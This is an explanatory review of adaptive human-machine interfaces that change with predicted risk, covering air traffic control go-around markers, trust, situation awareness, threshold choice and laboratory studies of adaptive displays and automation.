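# Human-machine interfaces that adapt to predicted risk: operator awareness, automation surprise and trust

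## What a risk-driven interface is and how it works

A risk-driven interface is a display, alarm or control panel that changes automatically when a model's estimate of upcoming danger crosses a set level. These interfaces are meant to draw the operator's attention to a problem while there is still time to act. The operator is whoever monitors or controls the process, such as a pilot, plant operator or nurse. Designers have proposed or built such interfaces for air traffic control, cockpits, cars, industrial control rooms and hospital wards.

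For example, a radar screen in a control tower shows one aircraft about to depart and another, with a yellow marker, descending towards the airport. A few miles from the runway, the yellow marker turns red because a model predicts that the pilots will abandon the landing and climb away, which controllers call a go-around. A go-around is routine and safe in itself, but the climbing aircraft may come too close to one that has just taken off, so the controller now has a reason to hold the departure on the ground. When the arriving aircraft has climbed to the altitude set for the procedure, its marker turns white.

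*Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) describes this design, which comes from the EU-funded research project SafeOPS. Controllers saw it only in workshops, as animations that replayed real traffic. The prediction software was not ready for a live simulation, and the designers had not settled on red as the final colour.

### From data to display and back

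*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes a cycle that all adaptive systems share. Sensors and data feeds supply information, software assesses the situation, another component selects a change, the machine or its interface carries it out, and the system returns to normal when the change is no longer needed. In a risk-driven interface, the assessment is an estimate of danger.

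For each approach, the model uses 32 variables to calculate how likely a go-around is, based on past approaches with known outcomes. The variables cover the flight, the weather, the airport and how the pilots are flying the approach, at distances between 10 and 4 nautical miles from the runway. Aircraft positions arrive roughly every ten seconds and weather reports only every twenty minutes, so the model can miss rapid changes.

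Someone must then choose the threshold at which a marker turns from yellow to red, because the likelihood of a go-around can take any value between zero and one. A lower threshold catches more go-arounds but also turns more markers red for aircraft that then land normally.

Once the marker has changed, the controller decides how to respond. If the departing aircraft is still waiting, the controller can withhold its take-off clearance. If it has begun to roll, the controller may still be able to cancel the take-off, depending on the aircraft's speed. If it is already in the air, the controller can keep it below the altitude the other aircraft will climb to, or send it in another direction. Controllers can do all of this today, but later, because a crew busy with a go-around may take several tens of seconds to report it, according to Humm and Abate.

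Designers have thought least about how the interface returns to normal. Feigh and colleagues note that earlier discussions dealt mainly with what starts a change and less with how long it should last or what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused accidents. In the tower, if the estimate hovers around the cut-off, the marker could flip between yellow and red several times in a minute. A common engineering remedy is to use a higher level to switch the signal on and a lower one to switch it off, though the signal then sometimes outlasts the danger.

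### What can change

Feigh and colleagues sort the possible changes into four classes: who performs a task, when tasks happen, how the person and the machine exchange information, and what information the machine presents. A slightly finer division is more useful for interfaces that respond to danger.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Emphasis | The marker of an arriving aircraft turns from yellow to red (Humm and Abate) |
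| Content shown or hidden | A car's map shows more detail in slow city driving and a wider view on a fast rural road (Feigh and colleagues) |
| Layout | A helicopter cockpit reconfigures itself according to the crew's current, planned and completed tasks (Feigh and colleagues) |
| Timing of warnings | An airliner holds back minor warnings during take-off and landing (Feigh and colleagues); some experimental cars warn a distracted driver earlier |
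| Advice | A conflict-detection tool suggests that one aircraft turn 10 degrees to the right (Humm and Abate) |
| Who performs a task | A naval system classifies routine targets and leaves the difficult ones to the operator (Feigh and colleagues) |

Several of these examples respond to speed or flight phase rather than to estimated danger, but they show the type of change that a risk estimate could also trigger.

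The six types differ in the harm they cause when the model is wrong. A false red marker takes some of the controller's attention and may delay a departure. Hiding content can do more harm. In *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, an early study of cockpit displays that change in real time, Bennett (1997) says the worst case is an interface that removes information the pilot needs at that moment.

They also differ in the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine does. With the red marker, the machine senses and analyses while the controller chooses and acts. A machine that suggests a turn of 10 degrees takes on part of the choice, and one that steers or brakes by itself also takes over the action. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, reserve "adaptive interface" for systems that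 change only the interaction and use "adaptive automation" for those that take over some of the work. Feigh and colleagues use "adaptive automation" for both, so a study's title does not reliably show which kind of system its participants used.

### What sets off a change

The trigger is the measured or predicted quantity that sets off a change. The machine makes the change in an adaptive system, while the operator makes it in an adaptable one, for instance by pressing a button to simplify a crowded screen. In some intermediate designs, the machine proposes a change and waits for approval.

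Feigh and colleagues divide triggers into five classes based on the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time and place. The last four are external to the operator. For example, wind speed is an environmental trigger for wind turbines, which turn their blades out of the wind above a certain speed. A cockpit display might change ten miles before the aircraft starts its descent. The predicted go-around is also an external trigger, since it is a forecast of what the arriving aircraft will do.

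Operator triggers include requests from the operator, which make the system adaptable, and measurements of the operator's condition. Researchers have estimated fatigue or workload from reaction times, a car's drift within its lane, eye movements, heart activity and the brain's electrical activity. Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive systems for this purpose because people may misjudge their own mental state. Automated estimates are also imperfect. In one study that Feigh and colleagues cite, a model's predictions of whether a person was interruptible matched the person's own reports 78% of the time.

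Some systems combine the two. A collision warning might come earlier when a car is closing on the one in front and the driver is looking away, since neither fact alone makes the situation urgent. In an example from Feigh and colleagues, the machine responds to the combination of high workload, the current task and the state of the system by taking over low-priority tasks until the critical one is done.

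An experiment in which brain activity switches an aid on and off can show how people cope with a changing interface. Because it involves no prediction of outside danger, it cannot show whether they would do well with an interface that relies on one.

### Learned probabilities and deterministic projections

Automatic warnings are much older than machine learning. Air traffic controllers have long used short-term conflict alert, a tool that projects the tracks of two aircraft up to two minutes ahead and flashes a warning if the aircraft would pass too close to each other. The projection is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and it holds only if nothing changes. Humm and Abate report that some versions extend each flight path in a straight line, and so raise a false alarm when an aircraft is about to level off safely below another.

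A learned model estimates the chance of a go-around by comparing the current approach with thousands of earlier ones. A well-calibrated estimate of 80% means that about 80 of every 100 such approaches ended in a go-around, but this particular crew may still land. A controller who doubts a conflict alert can check the geometry of the two tracks, but one who doubts a red marker has nothing comparable to check unless the display also gives reasons. Humm and Abate conclude that controllers, who are used to deterministic information, would have to learn how to handle probabilistic information.

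Precision and recall measure how good such a model is. Precision is the share of its risk signals that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous events that it signals in advance. At one of the two airports in the SafeOPS project, 35 of every 10,000 approaches ended in a go-around. The model flagged about 15 of these, along with 2 aircraft that landed. Its precision was therefore about 90% and its recall about 43%.

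Overall accuracy would hide all this, because a model that never predicted a go-around would be right for 9,965 approaches out of 10,000. A controller also learns little from an unchanged marker. The chance of a go-around is 35 in 10,000 before any prediction and still about 20 in 10,000 for an aircraft whose marker stays yellow.

### Trust, reliance and surprise

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Measuring it is a separate problem, and it can differ from what operators do. Researchers distinguish two behaviours, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system signals danger, as when the controller holds a departure because a marker has turned red. Reliance means not checking or acting while the system gives no warning, as when the controller stops watching an arrival because its marker is still yellow. With the model above,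 compliance would usually be justified, but reliance would leave the controller unprepared for more than half of all go-arounds.

Over-reliance means depending on the system more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its false signals or by missing what it misses. Hinss and colleagues mention a passenger ship that ran aground, at a cost of more than $7 million, after its crew left navigation to the automatic system for about 24 hours. An operator who trusts the system too little may ignore a good warning and so get no benefit from it. The usual goal is for operators to trust the system as much as it deserves, which Hinss and colleagues, following the researchers Lee and See, call calibrated trust.

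An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. A classic example is an autopilot that disconnects without the crew noticing. A risk-driven interface can also surprise the operator by changing the display at an unexpected time or in an unexpected way. Feigh and colleagues list as an open question whether designers can avoid such surprises at all.

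### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Most claims for these interfaces concern situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined at three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The controller in the tower sees the red marker, understands that a go-around would bring the arriving aircraft close to the departing one, and pictures where both will be in a minute. Awareness can fail even at the first level. Hinss and colleagues describe an airliner that crashed in Florida after its crew of three, busy with a broken light bulb, failed to notice that they were losing altitude.

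A risk-driven interface gives the operator a ready-made projection. It may or may not also improve the operator's perception and understanding, and researchers need a way to measure each level of awareness to find out.

The best-tested way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask the operator questions with right and wrong answers, such as which aircraft is descending or which two will conflict. The usual version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Measuring Situation Awareness*, an overview of fourteen systematic reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. However, all the support for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. Freezing the task is also hard outside a simulator, and *Situation Awareness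 Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes this problem for real road traffic. A variant that asks the questions while the task continues detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and its scores partly reflect workload because operators may wait until they are less busy to answer.

Self-rating, in which operators score their own awareness on a scale after the task, is easier to run, but people cannot report what they never noticed. Most studies in the same overview found no significant correlation between self-ratings and SAGAT scores, and the ratings appear to reflect confidence, workload and how well the task went. Operators' reports that a new display made them more aware are therefore weak evidence that it did.

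Eye tracking records where operators look, in what order and for how long, without interrupting them. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* notes that eye tracking misses whatever operators hear. Little research has established its validity as a measure of awareness, and operators can look at a marker without understanding it. Four of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation.

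Good performance does not prove that an operator is aware of the situation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. An operator can do the right thing because the display prompted it, with little idea of what is going on.

### Kinds of evidence

A direct test of a risk-driven interface needs a learned risk model, an interface that changes, and trained operators. Few studies have all three. The SafeOPS workshops had trained controllers and a changing display, but the display was an animation and the risk model was not running.

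Theory can show why an effect is plausible and where to look for it, but not how large it is. Laboratory experiments isolate causes because researchers can change only the interface, but the participants are often students and the tasks simple. Simulations with professionals involve real skills and procedures, but they usually have few participants and far more emergencies per hour than a normal shift.

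Road trials show how drivers behave over weeks or months in ordinary traffic, but crashes are so rare that researchers mostly have to count near misses or measure braking times. Hospital trials can compare deaths or transfers to intensive care. However, hospitals usually introduce the risk score, the alarm and the staff's response together, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from the interface.

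Accident reports describe in detail how automation and operators failed together, but they can't be used to estimate how often automation surprises occur, because nobody investigates the flights on which the same surprise did no harm. Surveys cover many operators and can suggest how common an experience is, though they depend on what people remember and choose to report.

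## Arguments for and against letting the interface change itself

Engineers and psychologists debated displays that change by themselves decades before anyone connected one to a learned risk model. Their arguments concern the change itself, so they apply regardless of what triggers it. Most are theoretical, with support from a few small experiments, none of which combined a learned risk model, a changing interface and trained operators.

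### The case for adaptation

An operator can look closely at only one part of a display at a time, and most of the display shows nothing unusual for most of a shift. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that automatic alarms are needed to detect rare faults.

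Fatigue makes the problem worse. In one experiment that Hinss and colleagues describe, people who had worked on a task for a long time became worse at directing their attention deliberately, but salient objects still caught their attention as easily as before. A tired controller who has stopped scanning the arrivals carefully may therefore still notice a marker that turns red, although the experiment used a simple laboratory task and not a radar screen.

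A fixed display is also a compromise between situations. A plant operator needs different information during start-up than during routine running, and a screen that shows enough for both is always crowded. The right amount of help with the work itself also depends on the situation. Bainbridge reports that people in a study by Ephrath and Young controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. She infers that help is most useful when workload is high. Chu and Rouse had already used this idea in a 1979 experiment. When the operator was controlling manually, their computer took over decisions if one other task was waiting, but when an autopilot was on, it took over only if three were waiting.

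Supporters also expect operators to stay in practice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) argue in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that automation that varies with need can avoid the over-reliance, loss of skill and reduced awareness that come with fixed automation. An operator who works unaided for most of a shift gets practice that a full-time autopilot would take away. However, if the machine steps in only when danger is near, the operator practises only routine work.

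### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her starting point is that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

One reason is that operators' skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on automation for lessons about office work, and they list loss of knowledge through inactivity among automation's long-term effects.

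Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who sees a marker suddenly turn red learns one fact but little about the rest of the process, and may have only a minute to act.

She also discusses a suggestion by Rouse, the engineer who worked with Chu, that a computer could identify whether an operator was acting from habit or reasoning about the process, and change the display to match. Bainbridge replied that nobody knew how much this would confuse operators who had not asked for the change. People need time to move from monitoring to controlling even when they decide to do so themselves, and she expected a similar delay after a change of display. A later task-switching experiment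 that Hinss and colleagues cite gives this some support, since people reacted faster after a switch if they had more time to prepare.

A display that suits normal operation can hide the early signs of a fault. Even if a display fits the situation perfectly, operators may learn little about how the process works when the screen makes everything obvious, because people remember best what they have had to think about.

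These objections apply mostly to interfaces that replace one display with another. Bainbridge wanted artificial help for noticing rare events, including alarms on alarms if necessary. She advised keeping essential types of information permanently available and making sure that different displays fit together. A marker that changes colour on an otherwise unchanged radar screen satisfies both conditions. It does not solve another problem she raises, which is who notices when the alarm system stops working. A yellow marker looks the same whether the model predicts a landing or has failed, unless the screen also shows that the model is running.

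### Unpredictable changes

According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that adaptive automation could make systems less predictable. Operators learn where everything is on a fixed display and can find it almost without thinking. If the display also changes with a running estimate of risk, the same traffic can look different at different times, and operators have to work out whether the traffic has changed or only the estimate.

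Automatic changes can be predictable. Airliners hold back minor warnings on every take-off, for example, so crews come to expect it. Changes that depend on a learned model are harder to anticipate, because no controller can combine 32 variables mentally. Designers may therefore have to accept a simpler, less accurate rule if they want operators to be able to anticipate the changes.

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) found that users were more satisfied when the interface was more predictable and when it was more accurate. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive features more. This favours accuracy, but the experiment used ordinary computer interfaces, where a confusing change does the user little harm.

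Another remedy is to announce changes in advance. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with controllers about a prototype assistant that can take over minor tasks, such as changing transponder codes. The assistant offers more help when current or predicted traffic, workload or strain is high. The workshops involved trained operators and a changing interface, but no learned model of outside danger. Controllers wanted five or six minutes' notice of changes in the assistant's role, and described three minutes as uncomfortable. A forecast of heavier traffic can give that much notice, but a predicted go-around cannot, because an aircraft ten miles from the runway lands about four minutes later.

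### Letting the operator choose

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose instead an adaptable system in which the operator delegates tasks to the machine much as a supervisor delegates to a subordinate. The operator uses a "playbook" like a sports team's, in which one name stands for a sequence of actions. In an example from Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, the operator calls "overfly target" and the software selects an uncrewed aircraft, plans a route and takes the pictures. The operator can give more detailed orders, down to individual points on the route.

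Operators who ask for a change know it is coming. Miller and Parasuraman argue that the flexibility of letting operators ask for changes can improve awareness and performance and balance workload. They describe a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed aircraft.

However, an overloaded operator may have no time to choose. Bainbridge pointed out that requesting a different display adds work for someone already trying to keep up with a changing process. A risk-driven interface poses a more basic difficulty, because operators cannot ask for a danger to be highlighted before they know about it.

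Some designs divide the decision between operator and machine. Miller lists seven levels of authority that an operator can delegate, from none to full. At the approval level, the machine makes a plan and waits for consent, while at the override level it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. He argues that delegation saves no work unless the operator gives up some authority, but warns that the operator may override the machine too late.

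In one mode of the prototype that Veyrié and colleagues showed to controllers, the assistant asks before taking a task. In another, it takes the task and gives the controller five seconds to refuse. The two expert controllers in the final workshop said five seconds was much too short and preferred 10 or, better still, 15. They also wanted to be able to take back any task the assistant had not yet started. The workshops did not measure how long a busy controller needs.

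Operators could also choose the rule in advance and let the machine apply it. Miller suggests that they could use his framework before a mission as well as during it. A tower controller might decide at the start of a shift whether markers should turn red and at what probability. The controller would then not have to spend time on that choice during an emergency, though a setting that suits a quiet morning may be wrong for a busy evening.

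### Setting the threshold

Decision theory offers a simple starting point for choosing the threshold. Let *p* be the predicted probability of danger, *M* the loss from a missed danger and *F* the loss from a needless change. Assume that there is no loss when the interface correctly changes or correctly stays the same.

If the interface changes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the change is needless whenever no danger follows. If it stays the same, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Changing is cheaper when

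*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless change, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The table compares the two policies for 100 situations with the same predicted probability.

| Predicted probability | Cost of changing every time | Cost of never changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99*F* | 50*F* |
| 2% | 98*F* | 100*F* |
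| 10% | 90*F* | 500*F* |

At the 2% risk threshold, changing the interface is barely worthwhile, and 98 of every 100 changes made at that estimate are needless. The share of needless changes falls as the estimate rises, because situations with higher estimates turn out to be dangerous more often.

*M* should include only harm the interface could have prevented. If the operator would have noticed half the dangers anyway, *M* falls from 50*F* to 25*F* and the threshold rises to about 4%.

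*F* depends on what changes. If hiding part of the display does ten times as much harm as a needless red marker, its threshold should be about 17% instead of 2%. Advice should also have a higher threshold than plain information. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battlefield task in which an aid was correct 80% or 60% of the time. When the aid was wrong, participants' decisions became much less accurate if it had recommended or ranked options, but not if it had only listed information about them. The aid did not adapt, but the result suggests that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information.

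The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right, and small errors matter when the threshold is low. If a model predicts 2% when the true probability is 1%, and the threshold lies between the two, the interface changes when it should have stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that *F* is not constant. An operator who has just seen 98 needless changes may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Hinss and colleagues call this loss of sensitivity alert fatigue and cite examples from health care, mining and construction. The harm from a needless change therefore includes both the immediate distraction and weaker responses later.

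For example, suppose that the distraction causes 1 unit of harm, a missed danger causes 50, and each needless change adds 4 units of expected later harm. *F* is then 5, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 9%. A 9% threshold would lead to fewer needless changes, so each might do less harm, and a somewhat lower threshold might then be best. Designers cannot find the right threshold from the formula alone, because they also need to know how operators' responses change with experience.

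### Flicker

The marker flickers when the risk estimate hovers around the threshold. The usual fix is to use separate levels for switching the marker on and off, and to leave the display unchanged while the estimate is between them.

The table shows invented readings at ten-second intervals. One marker uses a single threshold of 0.30, while the other turns red at 0.35 and returns to yellow at 0.25.

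| Seconds | Estimate | Single level of 0.30 | On at 0.35, off at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | yellow | yellow |
| 10 | 0.31 | red | yellow |
| 20 | 0.29 | yellow | yellow |
| 30 | 0.32 | red | yellow |
| 40 | 0.29 | yellow | yellow |
| 50 | 0.33 | red | yellow |
| 60 | 0.36 | red | red |
| 70 | 0.33 | red | red |
| 80 | 0.31 | red | red |
| 90 | 0.27 | yellow | red |
| 100 | 0.24 | yellow | yellow |

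The marker changes colour six times with a single level but only twice with separate levels. However, separate levels delay the first change to red by 50 seconds, in which time an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers almost two nautical miles. If the estimate had peaked at 0.34, the marker would never have turned red with separate levels.

Designers can avoid the delay in switching on by lowering only the off level. With levels of 0.30 and 0.25, the marker in this example would turn red after 10 seconds and stay red until 100 seconds. The controller gets the earliest possible warning but sees red for longer, including when no danger follows. This makes sense when a missed danger does much more harm than a needless change.

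Veyrié and colleagues use separate levels and require the score to stay beyond a level for a minimum time before anything changes. The minimum time for reducing help is at least as long as the one for increasing it. They give no values for the levels or the times, so designers who adopt the scheme would have to find their own.

### The operator adapts too

Operators adjust their habits to an adaptive interface, though this may take weeks or months, while the interface adapts to the situation within seconds. For example, a controller who finds that red markers are usually right may gradually stop watching the yellow ones. The controller then catches fewer of the go-arounds that the model misses, which makes each miss more dangerous than it was when the designers set the threshold. If the designers respond by lowering the threshold, more markers turn red needlessly and the controller may start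 to ignore them.

The two processes interact more directly when the trigger is the operator's own behaviour. If a car warns earlier whenever the driver looks away, the driver may feel safer looking away for longer, which leads to more early warnings. Operators may also react to workload in ways designers don't expect. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators let the computer assign tasks when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy. If an adaptive system offers most of its help at busy times, operators may resist it most then.

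If a nurse acts on a warning and prevents a patient from deteriorating, the record shows a warning with no bad outcome. A model retrained on such records may come to rate similar patients as safe if the retraining doesn't account for the nurse's action.

### Claims that can be tested

The threshold formula follows from its assumptions, so no experiment can refute it. The ratio of *M* to *F* is partly a value judgement, for example about how many delayed departures are worth accepting to prevent one close encounter between aircraft. Researchers can test most of the other claims against observations.

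| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Help works best at moments of need | Give one group help when needed and another the same amount at random times | Both groups perform equally well |
| Occasional help keeps operators practised | Remove the help after several months and compare these operators with users of full-time automation | Both groups have lost as much skill |
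| Automatic changes confuse operators | Question operators just after a change that either they or the machine made | Awareness is the same in both cases |
| Busy operators have no time to choose | Increase the workload and record when they ask for help | They ask in time |
| Needless changes weaken later responses | Vary the number of needless changes and time the response to the next real danger | Responses are equally fast |

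Researchers can test the risk levels at which a change switches on and off without operators, by replaying recorded risk estimates, counting the colour changes and measuring the delays. Claims about skill and habit take much longer to test, because operators may behave differently after months with a new interface than on their first day.

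## Laboratory experiments on workload, performance and situation awareness

In most of the experiments in this section, the interface changed according to fixed rules, a timetable or measurements of the operator, such as brain activity or gaze. None of the experiments used a learned model to predict danger in the outside world, and only two relied mainly on trained operators.

Laboratory experiments can show whether adaptation lowers workload and improves performance, and whether it makes operators lose track of the situation. How to interpret the results depends on what the researchers compared the adaptive interface with. If operators perform better with an adaptive display than with an old tablet, the reason may simply be better graphics, but if they perform better than with a display that shows the same graphics all the time, the reason is probably the timing of the changes.

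### Changing displays

*Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces* (Lavie and Meyer, 2010) studied an in-car information system at four levels of adaptivity, from manual to fully adaptive. In each of two experiments, participants drove a simple simulator in three sessions while doing tasks on the system. The researchers measured how long the tasks took and how much the car's position in its lane varied.

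In familiar situations, the fully adaptive version helped everyone, especially older participants. In unfamiliar situations, which the interface was not adjusted to, workload rose substantially and performance fell. Intermediate levels of adaptation kept people involved and helped them improve at both kinds of task, though they could also do harm in unfamiliar situations. The experiments did not involve danger, but risk-driven interfaces may have the same problem, because emergencies are usually unfamiliar situations.

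*SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a risk-driven interface because danger triggered the change in display. Fifteen amateur drone pilots wore a virtual-reality headset and inspected a simulated building for defects such as cracks and leaks. While the autopilot flew, the display showed little except the camera picture, the flight path and the areas already covered. It switched to a safety view when the drone came close to an obstacle, lost its satellite positioning or ran low on battery, or when the pilot took manual control. The safety view moved the camera picture aside and showed the drone's position and heading, nearby obstacles, and a route home coloured according to the remaining battery. The triggers were fixed rules and mostly responded to problems that had already begun.

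Each pilot also used a conventional tablet and a fixed augmented-reality display that showed everything at once. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | Tablet | Fixed display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (lower is easier) | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.13 |
| Awareness rating | 17.47 | 21.40 | 24.07 |
| Access to safety information (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 5.87 | 5.07 |
| Defects marked | 83.2% | 79.3% | 71.7% |

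Pilots rated their awareness highest with the adaptive display and their access to safety information highest with the fixed one, but the two displays did not differ significantly on any measure. Compared with the tablet, the adaptive display was significantly better for workload and awareness, and the fixed display was significantly better for access to safety information. The differences in defects marked could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some support for augmented reality over a tablet but does not show that adaptation helps.

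The awareness score is also hard to interpret. It came from a questionnaire called the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, which combines ratings of the person's understanding, the demands of the task and the attention the person had available:

awareness = understanding − (demand − attention available)

A pilot's score therefore rises if the task feels less demanding, even if the pilot understands no more than before. For example, ratings of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for available attention give a score of 21. If only the demand rating falls, to 9, the score rises to 24. This three-point increase is about the same as the difference in scores between the fixed and adaptive displays.

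One amateur pilot felt insecure when the display left information out, and a professional who tried all three interfaces found it stressful when information he wanted did not appear. After a problem had passed, pilots had to press the autopilot button to return to the inspection view, and they often failed to do so. This failure occurred at the neglected last step of the adaptive cycle, the return to normal.

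### Filters for busy operators

Supporters of adaptation expect it to help most when operators are busy. *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested this with six employees of the Swedish defence company Saab. Five had military experience with radar systems, and the sixth was a human-factors engineer.

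Participants watched a map with 150 targets. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five of them, and participants had to click as many of the five as they could. In half of the rounds, a filter enlarged three of the five and faded everything else, including the other two. As a warning system, the filter had a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. No AI was running, and the filter stayed on for the whole one-minute round, so nothing in the situation triggered it.

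To raise the workload, the researchers played a series of spoken letters in some rounds. Participants had to notice when a letter matched the previous one or, in the hardest version, the one before that.

| Extra task | Better with filter | Better without filter | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match with the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the letter before that | 4 | 1 | 1 |

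Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps under high workload, but their sample is too small to establish this. If the filter made no difference, at least four of five untied participants would still do better in the same condition 37.5% of the time. The score is also an indirect measure of awareness, because it counts only the targets that participants found.

Participants found almost every highlighted target, even under the highest workload, but faded targets were harder to spot than the same kind of target on an unfiltered map. Whether such a filter helps overall therefore depends on its recall. If highlighting a target helps as much as fading one hurts, a filter with 60% recall does more good than harm, but one with 43% recall, like the go-around model in the SafeOPS project, would do more harm than good.

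When there was no letter task, all six participants felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it, but under the highest workload their ratings favoured the filter. The two youngest participants did better without the filter in the easier rounds. This is consistent with Lavie and Meyer's finding of a larger benefit for older people, but two participants are not much evidence.

In an earlier test, Hallenberg and Palmgren showed four operators a screen with several windows that could switch automatically to a new target or area. The operators understood a change in one window, but two simultaneous changes confused them and they could not follow three. A risk model that raises several alarms at once could cause the same problem.

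Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, linked the display to the operator's actual workload. Twelve student controllers near the end of their three-year training wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers first calibrated the software on each student's signals during three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software then classified workload as high or low while the student handled 15 minutes of simulated traffic that began easy and became hard.

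When workload was high, the radar display hid non-critical alarms and removed aircraft that would not enter the student's sector. It also highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and replaced the blinking collision alert with a box that shrank around the aircraft's label. The students kept all their tasks, so only the display changed, although the paper's title refers to automation.

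The display changed more often in the hard part of the session, as the researchers intended. During that part, the EEG workload index was lower than in a comparable session with a fixed display. Students also operated the interface faster with the adaptive display, though this difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). They rated their workload lower too, but not significantly (*p* = 0.068). These ratings covered the whole session, including the easy part, when the display changed less often, so they may have diluted a real effect.

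The speed measure covered actions such as opening a menu and choosing a waypoint, adjusted for the number of aircraft handled. It did not capture how quickly students noticed a conflict, or whether they missed anything because the display had hidden it. Aricò and colleagues compared the adaptive display only with one that never made the four changes. A fixed display that included all four might have worked just as well, since a clearer collision alert may help whether or not the controller is busy.

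### Switching tasks between person and machine

A system can also use the same EEG method to give the operator more work when attention fades. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested this with 14 professional Italian controllers in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*. They wanted to keep controllers from being "out of the loop", meaning so detached from an automated process that they struggle to take over.

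Each controller worked two 45-minute sessions, supervising about 100 simulated flights around Munich in each. In one session, automation stayed at its highest level and resolved conflicts by itself. In the other, the software checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes and reduced the automation if vigilance had been mostly low. The controller then had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The display also began to highlight predicted conflicts and aircraft the controller had not looked at, the sector grew, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

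On a vigilance index that ran from about 0 (low) to 1 (high), controllers averaged 0.42 without adaptive automation and 0.51 with it. The share of time that the software classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. Both differences were statistically significant, but they come from the same index that controlled the automation. The software had learned this index by comparing the first five minutes of a monotonous 15-minute session with the last five. If manual work itself changes the brain signals, the index will rise even if controllers understand the traffic no better.

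Gaze provides more independent evidence. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session (*p* = 0.045). However, when automation was low, they had to accept each new aircraft by hand, which they could hardly do without looking at it. They also moved their gaze less often (4.3 fixations per second compared with 4.6). Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret this as more careful looking, but a lower rate by itself could also mean less monitoring.

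Ratings of workload and mind-wandering did not differ significantly. The abstract refers to performance results, but the researchers had no measure of the controllers' performance, because at the highest level the automation did all the work. They also note that the experiment lacked a session in which automation changed at random times, so the benefit could come from having more work, regardless of whether it came when vigilance was low.

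*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) tested opposite responses to drivers looking away from a simulator screen for 1.5 seconds, which an eye tracker detected. Thirty-one people drove a simulated car on a desktop computer at a constant 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Six times in less than six minutes, they heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel.

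In backup mode, participants normally steered and the automation took over when they looked away. In forced mode, the automation normally steered and handed control back to participants when they looked away. Forced mode resembles systems in some real cars that return control to an inattentive driver. In both modes, the normal arrangement resumed after the participant had looked at the screen for about 4.5 seconds. The table gives median results.

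| Measure | Manual | Backup mode | Forced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Same distance while the person steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0 to 100%) | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

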